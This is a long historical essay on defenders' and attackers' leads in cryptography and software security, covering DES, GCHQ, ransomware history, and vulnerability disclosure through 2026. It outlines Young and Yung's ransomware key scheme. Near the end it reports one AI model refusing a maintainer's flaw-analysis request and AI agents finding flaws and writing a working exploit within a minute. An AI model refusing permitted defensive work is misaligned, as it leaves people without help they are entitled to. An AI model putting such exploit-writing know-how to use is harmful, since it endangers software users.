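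Biham and Shamir began working on the attack in 1988 and presented it at a conference in August 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1991) reported that it was faster than brute force against versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, but not against the full 16. In *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, a write-up of the conference for an online discussion group, the programmer John Gilmore (1990) thought this could hardly be a coincidence and asked, "Guess how many rounds DES uses?" Biham and Shamir soon improved the attack to the 2<sup>47</sup> figure. Shortly before their 1993 book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that his team had known about the method since 1974, but he would not say whether it was the strongest attack the team knew. He published the full story in 1994.

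The discovery lead was therefore 16 years (1974 to 1990), or 14 if it ended when Biham and Shamir started work. It was shorter if a foreign intelligence agency found the method and also kept it secret, and the NSA's own lead was longer if it knew before IBM did. Nearly all of this time was usable, because the designers built in the protection before anyone installed DES and customers never had to repair anything. Subtracting the three years before the government adopted DES still leaves 13 years.

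### Designers who did not know

The secrecy protected people who used DES as IBM designed it, but it left other designers to make mistakes that IBM knew how to avoid. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT developed FEAL, a cipher meant to run fast on small processors. The first version had four rounds, and the cryptographer Bert den Boer broke it in 1988 with at most 10,000 chosen plaintexts. NTT's designers doubled the rounds to eight. They described both versions as better than DES in several respects. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with about 128 chosen plaintexts, while DES required about a trillion times as many. NTT then let users add more rounds, but Biham and Shamir could still break versions with up to 31 rounds faster than brute force could.

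The attack also broke American designs. Ralph Merkle, who also designed a security function for Xerox, had proposed a cipher called Khafre, and Biham and Shamir could break its 16-round version in about an hour on a personal computer. Attempts to improve DES were vulnerable too, because the people making them did not know why IBM had arranged it as it had. One variant was supposed to be faster than DES and just as secure. Biham and Shamir broke it with six chosen plaintexts in less than a fifth of a second.

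These were demonstrations by researchers, and none of them shows that a thief or spy read anyone's messages. They do show that many people were relying on or being offered ciphers that experts at IBM could probably have warned them about. But publishing the attack in 1974 would have exposed every weak cipher already in use before its owners could replace it. Coppersmith's explanation suggests, though, that protecting those owners was not the main concern. An advantage over other countries in cryptography presumably included being able to read their messages, so the knowledge that gave DES users a defensive lead may have given the NSA an offensive lead against everyone else.

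### A second attack

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack on DES, called linear cryptanalysis. It exploits places where a cipher is almost linear. If the XOR of certain input and output bits is 0 noticeably more or less than half the time, an attacker with enough messages can use the bias to work out bits of the key.

IBM's designers had partly guarded against Matsui's attack. They had a rule that no single output bit of an S-box should come close to being an XOR of input bits. But as far as Coppersmith could remember, they had no such rule for combinations of output bits, and he thought adding one would have made DES stronger. Matsui's attack needed about 2<sup>47</sup> plaintexts, roughly as many as the differential attack, but the attacker only had to know them, not choose them. Coppersmith judged the attack much harder than trying every key. Still,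 knowing about the differential attack 16 years early had given the designers only limited protection against a closely related one.

### The price of trying every key

DES finally lost people's confidence because of its short key, which critics had noticed as soon as the design appeared. Whitfield Diffie, then a young researcher at Stanford, first estimated that a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. Diffie (1998) recalls in *Foreword to Cracking DES* that by the time he and Martin Hellman published the estimate in 1977, it had fallen to $20 million for a machine that could find a key in a day. Their machine would have used a million chips, each testing a million keys a second.

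Officials were less worried. At a government workshop in 1976, the Bureau's staff said a search with their existing computers would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try all the keys. The Senate committee reported that most scientists it consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. That forecast seems to have been right, but DES stayed in use much longer.

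| Machine | Cost | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie's first estimate, 1975 | $650 million | a week |
| Diffie and Hellman's estimate, 1977 | $20 million | a day |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| EFF's working machine, 1998 | about $210,000 | 4.5 days on average |

Some critics were too pessimistic about DES. In 1981 Robert Jueneman predicted that by 1985 a half-million-dollar machine could find a key every hour. The 1998 machine cost a little less than half as much but was much slower. Michael Wiener, an engineer at the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research, wanted to replace such guesses with a design that others could check. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993) specified a chip down to its individual logic gates and priced it at $10.50. A machine with 57,600 of these chips would test nearly three trillion keys a second. Developing it would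 cost another $500,000. Diffie recalls Wiener remarking that a director at the company could have hidden the expense in an ordinary budget.

Wiener did not build the machine, and officials went on defending DES. In June 1997 the director of the FBI and the deputy director of the NSA told Congress that the government could not break such encryption by brute force. That month, volunteers pooling their computers over the internet found a DES key after searching for about five months. Officials cited the length of the search as evidence that brute force was impractical.

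The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. Gilmore managed the project, with a core team of fewer than ten people, all part-time. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine held about 1,500 custom chips and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours in July 1998, after trying a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers' computers together found the key to another challenge in less than 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

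EFF's machine was several times slower for its price than the one Wiener had designed five years earlier, so specialists learned little from it about what was possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier said in EFF's announcement that they had known for years that someone could build such a machine. Once EFF had built one, officials could no longer deny that it was possible. EFF described its machine as the first *unclassified* one, and intelligence agencies may well have had their own much earlier.

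Users had 21 years of public warning, from Diffie and Hellman's paper to EFF's machine. Attackers could read the same estimates, so this was not a discovery lead. A remedy, Triple DES, was available throughout. It encrypts each block three times with two or three different keys, and NIST says the Bureau and IBM's chief designer knew in the 1970s that this would work. But in about 2000, NIST still described the original 56-bit version as widely used for financial transactions. Replacing it had taken longer than the 21 years of warning, so the usable lead was negative. Diffie blamed the huge investment in DES equipment and expected people to keep using it for decades. American export rules made the delay worse by discouraging companies from selling anything stronger.

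### GCHQ's unused discovery

At about the same time, Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, made a more important discovery than IBM's but gained much less from it. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that people could send each other secret messages without first sharing a secret key, which is now called public-key encryption. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another by 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

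Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found a method equivalent to Cocks's the following year. GCHQ had therefore discovered the idea about six years earlier and the method about four years earlier. It seems to have made little use of either in that time. Computers were slow, and the agency already had ways of delivering keys to the embassies and armed forces it served.

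Secrecy was also a poor fit for public-key encryption, which GCHQ had discovered. IBM could protect its customers without telling them about the attack, because it had built the protection into DES. But public-key encryption is most useful to people who have had no chance to exchange a key, and they could not use a method that GCHQ kept secret.

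## From public-key encryption to ransomware, 1976–2017

The researchers who rediscovered public-key encryption outside GCHQ wanted it to keep messages private. Nearly thirty years passed before the first known case of a criminal using it against a victim, through ransomware, a program that locks someone's files so its makers can demand money for the key.

### Two keys instead of one

An ordinary cipher such as DES locks and unlocks messages with one shared key, which in the 1970s people usually sent by courier. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person two keys. Anyone may see the public key, which locks messages, but only the owner has the private key, which unlocks them. Knowing the public key must not help anyone work out the private one. Diffie and Hellman had no practical cipher that worked this way and called the problem "still largely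 open".

*A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978) introduced a public-key encryption method called RSA, after the initials of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. RSA relies on the fact that two prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. In the paper's small example, the primes are 47 and 59, and their product is 2773. The key's owner publishes 2773 and 17, and keeps 157 secret.

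Suppose someone wants to send the owner the word "IT". I is the ninth letter and T the twentieth, so the word becomes 0920. The sender raises 920 to the 17th power, divides by 2773 and keeps the remainder. The owner does the same to the result, using 157 in place of 17:

$$920^{17} \bmod 2773 = 948 \qquad\qquad 948^{157} \bmod 2773 = 920$$

The two steps cancel out because 17 × 157 is 2669, one more than 46 × 58, where 46 and 58 are the two primes less one. An eavesdropper who can factor 2773 into 47 and 59 can calculate 46 × 58 and then find 157. That takes seconds with a number this small, but Rivest and colleagues recommended 200-digit numbers, which they estimated would take 3.8 billion years to factor with the fastest method they knew.

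RSA's inventors suggested using it only to send a DES key and encrypting everything else with DES, because RSA was slower. Ransomware later combined public-key encryption with a faster cipher in much the same way.

### The AIDS disk

The first well-known attempt at extortion by encryption did not use public keys. In December 1989 someone mailed between 10,000 and 20,000 floppy disks, many to subscribers of a British computer magazine. The disks held a questionnaire about the user's risk of catching AIDS. As the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1990) explained, they also installed a hidden program that counted how often the computer started. After about 90 starts, the program scrambled the names of the files on the hard disk and told the user to renew the "lease" on the software by sending $189 or $378 to a post office box in Panama.

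Jim Bates, a British programmer, analyzed the program and found that it left the files' contents alone and changed only their names, replacing each character with another according to a table. The table was inside the program, so every victim already had the key. Bates wrote a free program that restored the names. A stronger cipher that used the same key to lock and unlock files would not have solved the attacker's problem, because the program needed the key to lock the files and an expert could read any key it carried.

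London police soon sought a warrant to arrest Joseph Popp, an American, on blackmail charges. According to WeLiveSecurity's *A Trojan Anniversary* (2009), the trial stopped because Popp was unfit to plead.

### Young and Yung's warning

Young and Yung, in *Cryptovirology* (1996), showed how an attacker could remove this weakness. Adam Young was at Columbia University and Moti Yung at IBM. They described cryptography as traditionally "defensive in nature" and thought it better to study its harmful uses than to wait for an attack. Theirs would work as follows:

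1. The attacker creates a pair of keys and puts only the public one in a virus.
2. On each computer, the virus makes up a random key and encrypts the files with it, using a fast ordinary cipher.
3. The virus locks the random key with the public key and erases the unlocked copy.
4. The victim sends the locked key to the attacker with the ransom. The attacker unlocks it with the private key and sends it back.

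An expert who analyzes this virus finds only the public key, which cannot unlock anything. Victims who pay cannot help the others, because each computer has a different random key. Young and Yung built such a virus for certain Macintosh computers and kept it contained. It was less than 7,000 bytes long and finished its attack in 12 seconds.

They had solved the cryptographic problem, but their plans for collecting the ransom were less practical. The virus would display the attacker's phone number, which the police could also have used to find the attacker. They suggested a public bulletin board as another way for the attacker and victim to communicate. They also imagined a virus that would find electronic money on the victim's computer, encrypt it, and hold it until the victim handed over half.

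They advised defenders to detect viruses early, make frequent backups and monitor which programs used encryption. They also warned that building strong encryption into operating systems could make computers less safe, because virus writers could then use it without understanding it.

In a later article, also called *Cryptovirology* (2017), Young and Yung recalled that some people took the warning seriously. Others said that the attack was no more useful to a criminal than wiping the hard drive, or that no victim would ever pay. An expert on computer viruses wrote that their 2004 book on the subject was of "little practical use" to people who seriously studied malicious software. Young and Yung are not neutral about this, but the critics who thought nobody would pay were wrong.

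### From Gpcode to CryptoLocker

Criminals were slow to use public-key encryption, and at first they used it badly. Gpcode, a program that mainly attacked Russian computers, began using RSA in January 2006. Securelist's *Malware evolution* (2006) recounts that the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab repeatedly broke its keys as the program's author made them longer.

| Gpcode version | Length of RSA key | Result |
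|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 56 bits | Antivirus companies broke it easily |
| June 2006 | 260 bits | Kaspersky broke it in under five minutes |
| June 2006 | 330 bits | Kaspersky broke it in under a day |
| 7 June 2006 | 660 bits | Kaspersky could restore files within a day |
| June 2008 | 1,024 bits | Nobody broke it |

A 56-bit RSA key is far weaker than a 56-bit DES key, because splitting a 56-bit number into primes is much quicker than trying every possible 56-bit key. Kaspersky beat the 660-bit version of the Gpcode ransomware only because its author had made mistakes, according to Securelist's *Gpcode* (2008). The 2008 version, which used a 1024-bit key, did not repeat them. Kaspersky asked volunteers to help break the key and estimated that it would take 15 million computers a year. Schneier on Security's *Kaspersky Labs Trying to Crack 1024-bit RSA* (2008) called that estimate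 far too optimistic.

The 2008 program followed Young and Yung's steps closely but used the ordinary cipher carelessly. Tromer (2008) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the Gpcode.ak ransomware virus* that this let a victim with about 10,000 encrypted files recover some of them without the private key.

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, was the first ransomware of this kind to succeed on a large scale. It used a 2,048-bit RSA key and usually demanded about $300. It had attacked more than 200,000 computers by April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* (2014).

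CryptoLocker's total earnings are uncertain. The department cited an estimate of $27 million in the first two months, but at $300 each, 90,000 victims would have had to pay, more than a third of everyone attacked by the following April. Lemos (2013) reported in *CryptoLocker Ransomware Likely Grabbed Millions of Dollars* that the security company SecureWorks put the minimum for the first 100 days at $380,000. The true figure was probably a few million dollars.

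Other criminals copied it quickly. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* analyses six families of ransomware from 2013 and 2014. By 2016 some criminals were renting out ransomware to others, and a Los Angeles hospital had paid $17,000 to get its files back. Young and Yung put the industry's income at an estimated $1 billion a year. That may be too high, since researchers who counted conservatively could trace only about $16 million in Bitcoin payments over two years.

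### Sixteen years or thirty-seven

Counting from each of the two publications gives these figures, rounded to the nearest year:

| Event | From Diffie and Hellman (November 1976) | From RSA (February 1978) |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Yung describe the attack, 1996 | 20 years | 18 years |
| Gpcode first uses RSA, January 2006 | 29 years | 28 years |
| CryptoLocker appears, September 2013 | 37 years | 36 years |

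The defensive lead ended with Gpcode, which locked real victims' files, although antivirus companies could unlock them. Young and Yung's paper did not end the lead because it was a demonstration, like the synthetic poliovirus.

Both starting dates overstate the defensive lead, because a published method protects nobody until people use it. Lotus Notes, an office program with RSA built in, went on sale in 1989, and PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email, followed in 1991. Counting from Lotus Notes gives a lead of about 16 years. Governments and some companies had used public-key encryption earlier in the 1980s, so the best estimate is between 16 and 29 years. Criminals may also have used it to hide their own messages before 2006, but that would not have been an attack on anyone.

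### What criminals lacked

Ransomware did not succeed until 2013, although the mathematics had been public since 1978 and the plan of attack since 1996. A common explanation for the delay is that criminals had no safe way to collect ransoms until Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank, began operating in 2009. *History and Evolution of Ransomware* (Nikkel, 2021) links the growth of ransomware after 2010 to Bitcoin, which made laundering money easier and less risky.

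Bitcoin cannot have been essential to early ransomware. Gpcode's victims paid through E-Gold and Liberty Reserve, two online payment services. Schneier on Security's *New Directions in Malware* (2006) quotes a report of ransoms from $50 to more than $2,000 paid through such services. CryptoLocker's victims could pay in Bitcoin, which the Justice Department described as the typical method, but Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) found that most had paid with MoneyPak, an American prepaid voucher. Fox-IT counted only 1,407 bitcoins in ransoms, then worth about $700,000.

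Bitcoin probably mattered more for the growth that followed. American prosecutors charged E-Gold with money laundering in 2007 and shut down Liberty Reserve in May 2013, but no company runs Bitcoin, so they had none to charge. MoneyPak worked only in the United States, and vouchers are more practical for a ransom of $300 than for one of $17,000. By June 2014 a successor, CryptoWall, accepted only Bitcoin, according to SonicWall's *Cryptowall Ransomware uses Bitcoin and TOR exclusively* (2014).

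Reaching victims was the main obstacle in 1989, when the sender of the AIDS disks had to mail thousands of them. Few home computers were permanently online even in 1996. But email worms were infecting computers around the world by 2000, six years before Gpcode used RSA and 13 before CryptoLocker, so limited internet access alone can't explain the rest of the delay.

Better organisation seems to explain much of CryptoLocker's greater success than Gpcode's. Gpcode's victims had to email someone calling himself Daniel Robertson, who would unlock one file free to prove that he could. The gang behind CryptoLocker already controlled between 500,000 and a million infected computers, which it had used to steal more than $100 million from American bank accounts. It could install CryptoLocker on those computers, and it gave each victim a separate Bitcoin address so that it could tell who had paid.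 It also cut the ransom from two bitcoins to 0.3 as Bitcoin's price rose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CryptoLocker's Ransom Haul Potentially Close to $1 Million in 100 Days*.

Gangs had also learned that victims would pay. In 2011 and 2012 they spread programs that locked the screen and displayed a fake police fine, which people paid with prepaid vouchers. An expert could usually remove these programs without the victim having to pay, so CryptoLocker's makers needed only to add proper encryption to a business that already worked. This explanation of CryptoLocker's timing fits the evidence better than Bitcoin alone, since Bitcoin had been available for more than four years when CryptoLocker appeared.

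### What defenders did in seventeen years

Young and Yung's paper gave defenders no discovery lead, because criminals could read it too. It does not seem to have helped criminals much. Ten years after it was published, Gpcode's author used a 56-bit key, a strange choice for someone who had read the paper.

Defenders made little use of the 17 years between the paper and CryptoLocker. Antivirus programs of the time mostly recognised viruses that someone had already analysed, a weakness that Virus Bulletin had pointed out after the AIDS disk. Kaspersky helped Gpcode's early victims by breaking keys, but warned in 2006 that it could do nothing against RSA used properly and that regular backups were the only answer. Virus Bulletin's *NCA issues alert on CryptoLocker ransomware* (2013) reports that British and American authorities issued alerts about CryptoLocker in November 2013, two months after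 it appeared.

Software makers ignored the advice to keep encryption out of operating systems. Microsoft built it into Windows, and the 2008 version of Gpcode used Microsoft's tools, just as Young and Yung had feared. Leaving the tools out would probably have achieved little, because Young and Yung had fitted all the encryption they needed into a tiny virus of their own, and a skilled attacker could have done the same. Legitimate programs also needed the tools to protect messages and payments. A more promising defence was to stop unfamiliar programs from altering a user's documents, but Microsoft added that option to Windows only in October 2017, five months after the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers.

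Backups were available throughout the 17 years, and a household could set one up in an afternoon, so anyone who took the advice could use nearly all of that time. But unlike IBM's protection for DES, backups required millions of people to act separately, against a crime most of them had never heard of. Some people who made backups still lost their files. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that CryptoLocker also encrypted any storage attached to the computer or its network, including backup drives that people had left plugged in.

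## Software flaws, patches and exploits, 1988–2026

CryptoLocker usually reached a computer because someone had opened an email attachment or because the gang already controlled the machine. WannaCry, the ransomware that struck in May 2017, instead copied itself from one computer to the next through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Programmers find thousands of such flaws every year, so researchers can compare how quickly defenders and attackers act across many cases.

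### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and can sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) describes what happens after someone finds it. A researcher may report it to the program's maker, while a criminal may write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to break in. The maker writes a patch, an update that removes the mistake, and the flaw usually becomes public when the patch comes out. Some users install the patch within hours and others never do, so attackers can use the flaw as long as any vulnerable computer remains.

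Defenders have a discovery lead if they find a flaw before attackers do, and a second lead if the patch comes out before the first attack. Security companies call this second lead *time to exploit*, which is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. It is negative when the attack came first. A flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix is called a *zero-day*.

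Releasing the patch puts the second lead at risk. The patch changes the program where the mistake is, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The maker cannot send the patch only to honest users. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its reaching users, and it is often longest when one company's code is used inside another's product. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, uses "upstream patch gap" for the part of this delay when the first company has fixed its code but the companies that build on it have not yet passed the fix on.

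### From the Morris worm to the 90-day deadline

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spread by itself across the internet. It used flaws in common Unix programs and guessed weak passwords. It copied itself so often that it brought machines to a standstill. The usual estimate is about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. Programmers at Berkeley sent out a first fix by the next morning, but many administrators did not receive it because they had disconnected from the network to escape the worm.

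Within weeks the US Defense Department had funded a response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers could report a flaw to CERT, which told the software's maker privately and published nothing until a fix existed. Critics complained that makers with no deadline left flaws open for months or years. From 1993 many of these critics used a mailing list called Bugtraq for *full disclosure*, publishing everything immediately, whether or not a patch existed. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw and that only embarrassment made companies act.

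*Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, chose 90 days and published at the deadline even if the maker had no patch. In 2020 it began withholding details for the full 90 days even when the maker finished early, to give users more time, as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. From 2021 it instead published 30 days after the patch if the maker met the deadline.

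### A testing tool that criminals adopted

Defenders also look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. Cobalt Strike, which the American programmer Raphael Mudge released in 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder already inside a company's network to find out whether its staff would notice. By 2016, a gang that emptied banks' cash machines relied on it so heavily that investigators named the gang Cobalt. The application lead was therefore about four years at most.

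Security testers use a program called Cobalt Strike to rehearse break-ins, and a convincing rehearsal requires most of what a real break-in does. The seller vetted its customers, but criminals used pirated copies. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found the program's main component in more than a quarter of its cases in 2021 but only 2 per cent in 2025. Microsoft and the program's current owner won a court order against pirated copies in 2023, and police took hundreds of servers offline in 2024. These measures probably helped, but criminals had also moved to similar tools that defenders were less used to spotting.

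### How long attackers kept their secrets

Zero-day attacks are hard to study because the victims do not know about them. Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec, studied past attacks using the company's records of the programs, harmless or not, that 11 million customers' computers had downloaded. The customers had consented to this record-keeping. Once a flaw became public and Symantec could recognise the files that exploited it, the two researchers searched the records to see when those files had first appeared.

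They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously identified 11 of these as zero-days. The attacks had gone unnoticed for 312 days on average, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. (The dates in their own table give a somewhat higher average, about 360 days.)

Bilge and Dumitras describe these durations as lower bounds. The 30-month attack first appears in February 2008, the month the records began, so it had probably started earlier. The method could also overstate a duration when a virus used several flaws, because an early version that relied on only one of them could make the attacks on the others look longer. The search missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed for the period, mostly because the attackers had varied their files or hidden the exploits in documents.

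On these figures, the defensive lead for such flaws was about −10 months. But few people suffered during those months, since 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose 2 to 100,000 times. Some of that rise may come from a change in method, since the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus alarms after it, so it is a weaker argument against full disclosure than it seems. The flaws that criminals began using only after disclosure are better evidence that they watched for announcements, since exploits for 42 per cent of those flaws appeared within 30 days.

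In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the American research institute RAND studied secret flaws using records from a group that develops exploits. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The group typically took 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

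Governments that keep flaws for spying want to know how likely others are to find them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the group's flaws, and in a typical 90 days, 0.87 per cent. This suggests that software makers also took little risk by keeping a flaw secret for 90 days while they wrote a patch. If the same odds applied to a company with 1,000 unpatched flaws, it could expect outsiders to disclose about nine of them in that time.

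The true risk was higher, because Ablon and Bogart could count a second discovery only if it became public. They would have missed a spy agency or a gang that found the same flaw and kept quiet. In the same year, Harvard researchers counted duplicate reports, mostly of flaws in browsers and phones, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were rediscovered within a year. Both estimates may be right for the flaws they cover, because more people search for flaws in browsers than in most other software.

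### From patch to attack

Worms supply the oldest figures for the time between patch and attack, because a worm makes itself obvious.

| Worm | Microsoft's patch | Outbreak | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | 17 October 2000 | 18 September 2001 | 336 |
| SQL Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |

Microsoft used similar figures at the time to warn customers that they had less and less time to install patches. The trend depends on which worms one includes. Code Red broke out in the summer of 2001, less than four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used and two months before Nimda. Nimda used several flaws, one of which Microsoft had patched only 173 days earlier.

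Mandiant has published the best-known recent series of figures on the average time between a flaw's patch and the first known attack on it. The series includes only flaws that attackers have used.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The first three values come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the fourth comes from Help Net Security. The fifth comes from Mandiant's annual review, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

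The fall from 63 days to −7 does not show that attackers take 70 days less to exploit a patch. The average mixes zero-days with flaws that attackers first used after the patch, so it changes when the mixture does. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, five of them 10 days before the patch and five 30 days after it. The average is

$$\frac{5 \times (-10) + 5 \times 30}{10} = 10 \text{ days}$$

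If the next year's ten flaws include eight of the first kind and two of the second, it becomes

$$\frac{8 \times (-10) + 2 \times 30}{10} = -2 \text{ days}$$

The average has dropped by 12 days, although no attacker has become faster. Something like this happened in 2023, when 97 of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied were zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes that year's fall partly to the high share of zero-days and partly to faster attacks on patched flaws. The number of zero-days has not grown steadily since. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track them for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

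Some of the dates are also estimates, because victims often do not disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. The series also leaves out most flaws, because attackers never used them. The figure of −7 days is therefore not a forecast for any individual patch.

The measurements are even harder to compare with one another, because each starts and stops a different clock.

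| Source | Flaws included | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | 18 zero-days, 2008–11 | first attack in the records | public disclosure | 312 days on average |
| Ablon and Bogart | one group's exploits, 2002–16 | the group finds the flaw | the exploit's "death", usually by disclosure | 6.9 years on average |
| Dates of worms | three large outbreaks, 2001–03 | patch | mass attack | 336, 185 and 26 days |
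| Mandiant | flaws that attackers used | patch | first known attack | −7 days on average in 2025 |

Attackers' head start is 312 days in the first row and seven in the last, but the two figures are not comparable, because the first study includes only zero-days, while Mandiant averages them with flaws that attackers first used weeks or months after the patch. The worms' figures are long partly because they end at the mass attack, and a quieter intruder may have used the same flaws earlier. Mandiant's figures are best compared with its own earlier ones, and even that comparison is evidence only that flaws under attack increasingly have no patch when the attack begins.

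### WannaCry's 59 days

The US National Security Agency had known for years about the flaw that WannaCry used, and former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had exploited it for spying for more than five years. Early in 2017 the agency told Microsoft about the flaw, apparently because someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and WannaCry began to spread on 12 May.

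Users had 59 days to install the patch before the WannaCry worm, which came 28 days after the leak. Other attacks came earlier. By late April, internet scans were finding tens of thousands of computers on which intruders had installed another of the leaked tools. The NSA's own break-ins were also offensive uses, and counting from them would put offense ahead of defense by several years. But the NSA had no interest in most companies and hospitals, so the 59-day figure is more useful for them.

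On 17 March, the English health service's technology agency told hospitals to install the patch, and it reminded them on 28 April. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Every infected organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Before installing a patch, a hospital may have to check that scanners and other equipment will still work, and sometimes wait for the equipment's maker to approve it.

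Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014. XP users who did not pay for special support had no lead, because Microsoft gave them the patch only after the outbreak began. But nearly all of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been free since March.

Some organisations had still not installed it by 27 June, when a second worm, NotPetya, used the same flaw along with stolen passwords. That was 105 days after the patch. For any organisation that NotPetya entered through this flaw, the usable lead against WannaCry was at best

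$$59 - 105 = -46 \text{ days}$$

The theft also bears on whether governments should keep flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders rarely discover and disclose a given flaw within a year, which suggests that keeping one secret is fairly safe. But the criminals behind WannaCry could copy the exploit from the internet without discovering the flaw themselves.

### When a rumour is enough

By 2026 the time between a visible fix and an attempted attack could be much shorter than 59 days. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, describes fixing a flaw in a piece of open-source web software. Someone had found the flaw with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable, and the trading firm Jane Street had passed him a private report of it. He posted a proposed fix publicly so that other programmers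 could check it. This would normally take a few days, with a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his own website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw.

Websites constantly receive automated probes, so the timing may be partly chance, although Madhavapeddy says these probes matched the flaw exactly. If people or programs were watching for his fix, they could have attacked for days before his users could install a finished patch.

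His other discovery is more troubling for coordinated disclosure. Before he studied the report in detail, he pointed AI agents at the affected code and told them roughly what kind of flaw to look for. Claude Fable refused because he was not part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders fuller access. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then produced a working exploit in under a minute. RAND's exploit developers had typically needed 22 days, though presumably for much harder targets.

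Keeping the details of a flaw secret protects users only if attackers cannot easily work them out from a hint. In a 2024 experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, an agent built on the model GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when given their published descriptions and 7 per cent without them. His own agents needed less than a published description. He fears that a question on a mailing list or an odd change to the code could now be enough to lead someone else's agent to a flaw. If he is right, maintainers will find it hard to ask for help with a flaw without revealing it.

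This is one person's experience with one flaw, and he had an advantage over most attackers because he knew which code to search. He also cites Mandiant's −7 days as a sign that AI has changed the race. The figure does not support this, because it covers 2025, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider that the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The attacks he lists from 2026 are better evidence. In one of them, the first attempt came nine hours after the flaw was announced, although nobody had published an exploit.

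Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws, but Madhavapeddy points out that maintainers must also write a patch that breaks nothing else and get it to users. Google can send updates directly to users of its Chrome browser, but maintainers of open-source software usually have no control over the computers that run it.

### Project Zero's shorter deadlines

Project Zero changed its rules on 13 November 2026 for similar reasons. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Attackers with similar tools are more likely to find the same flaws during the 90 days, so the low odds of rediscovery that Ablon and Bogart measured up to 2016 may no longer apply. She also thinks attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Waiting another 30 days before publishing the details would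 then protect nobody and could give users a false sense of safety.

Under the new policy, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The period is 90 days at first, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* illustrated the old rule with one flaw patched on day 47 and another on day 83. The table shows when the details of those two flaws would be published under each rule.

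| Patch ready | Old rule | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | day 77 | day 90 | day 60 | day 30 |
| Day 83 | day 113 | day 90 | day 60 | day 30 |

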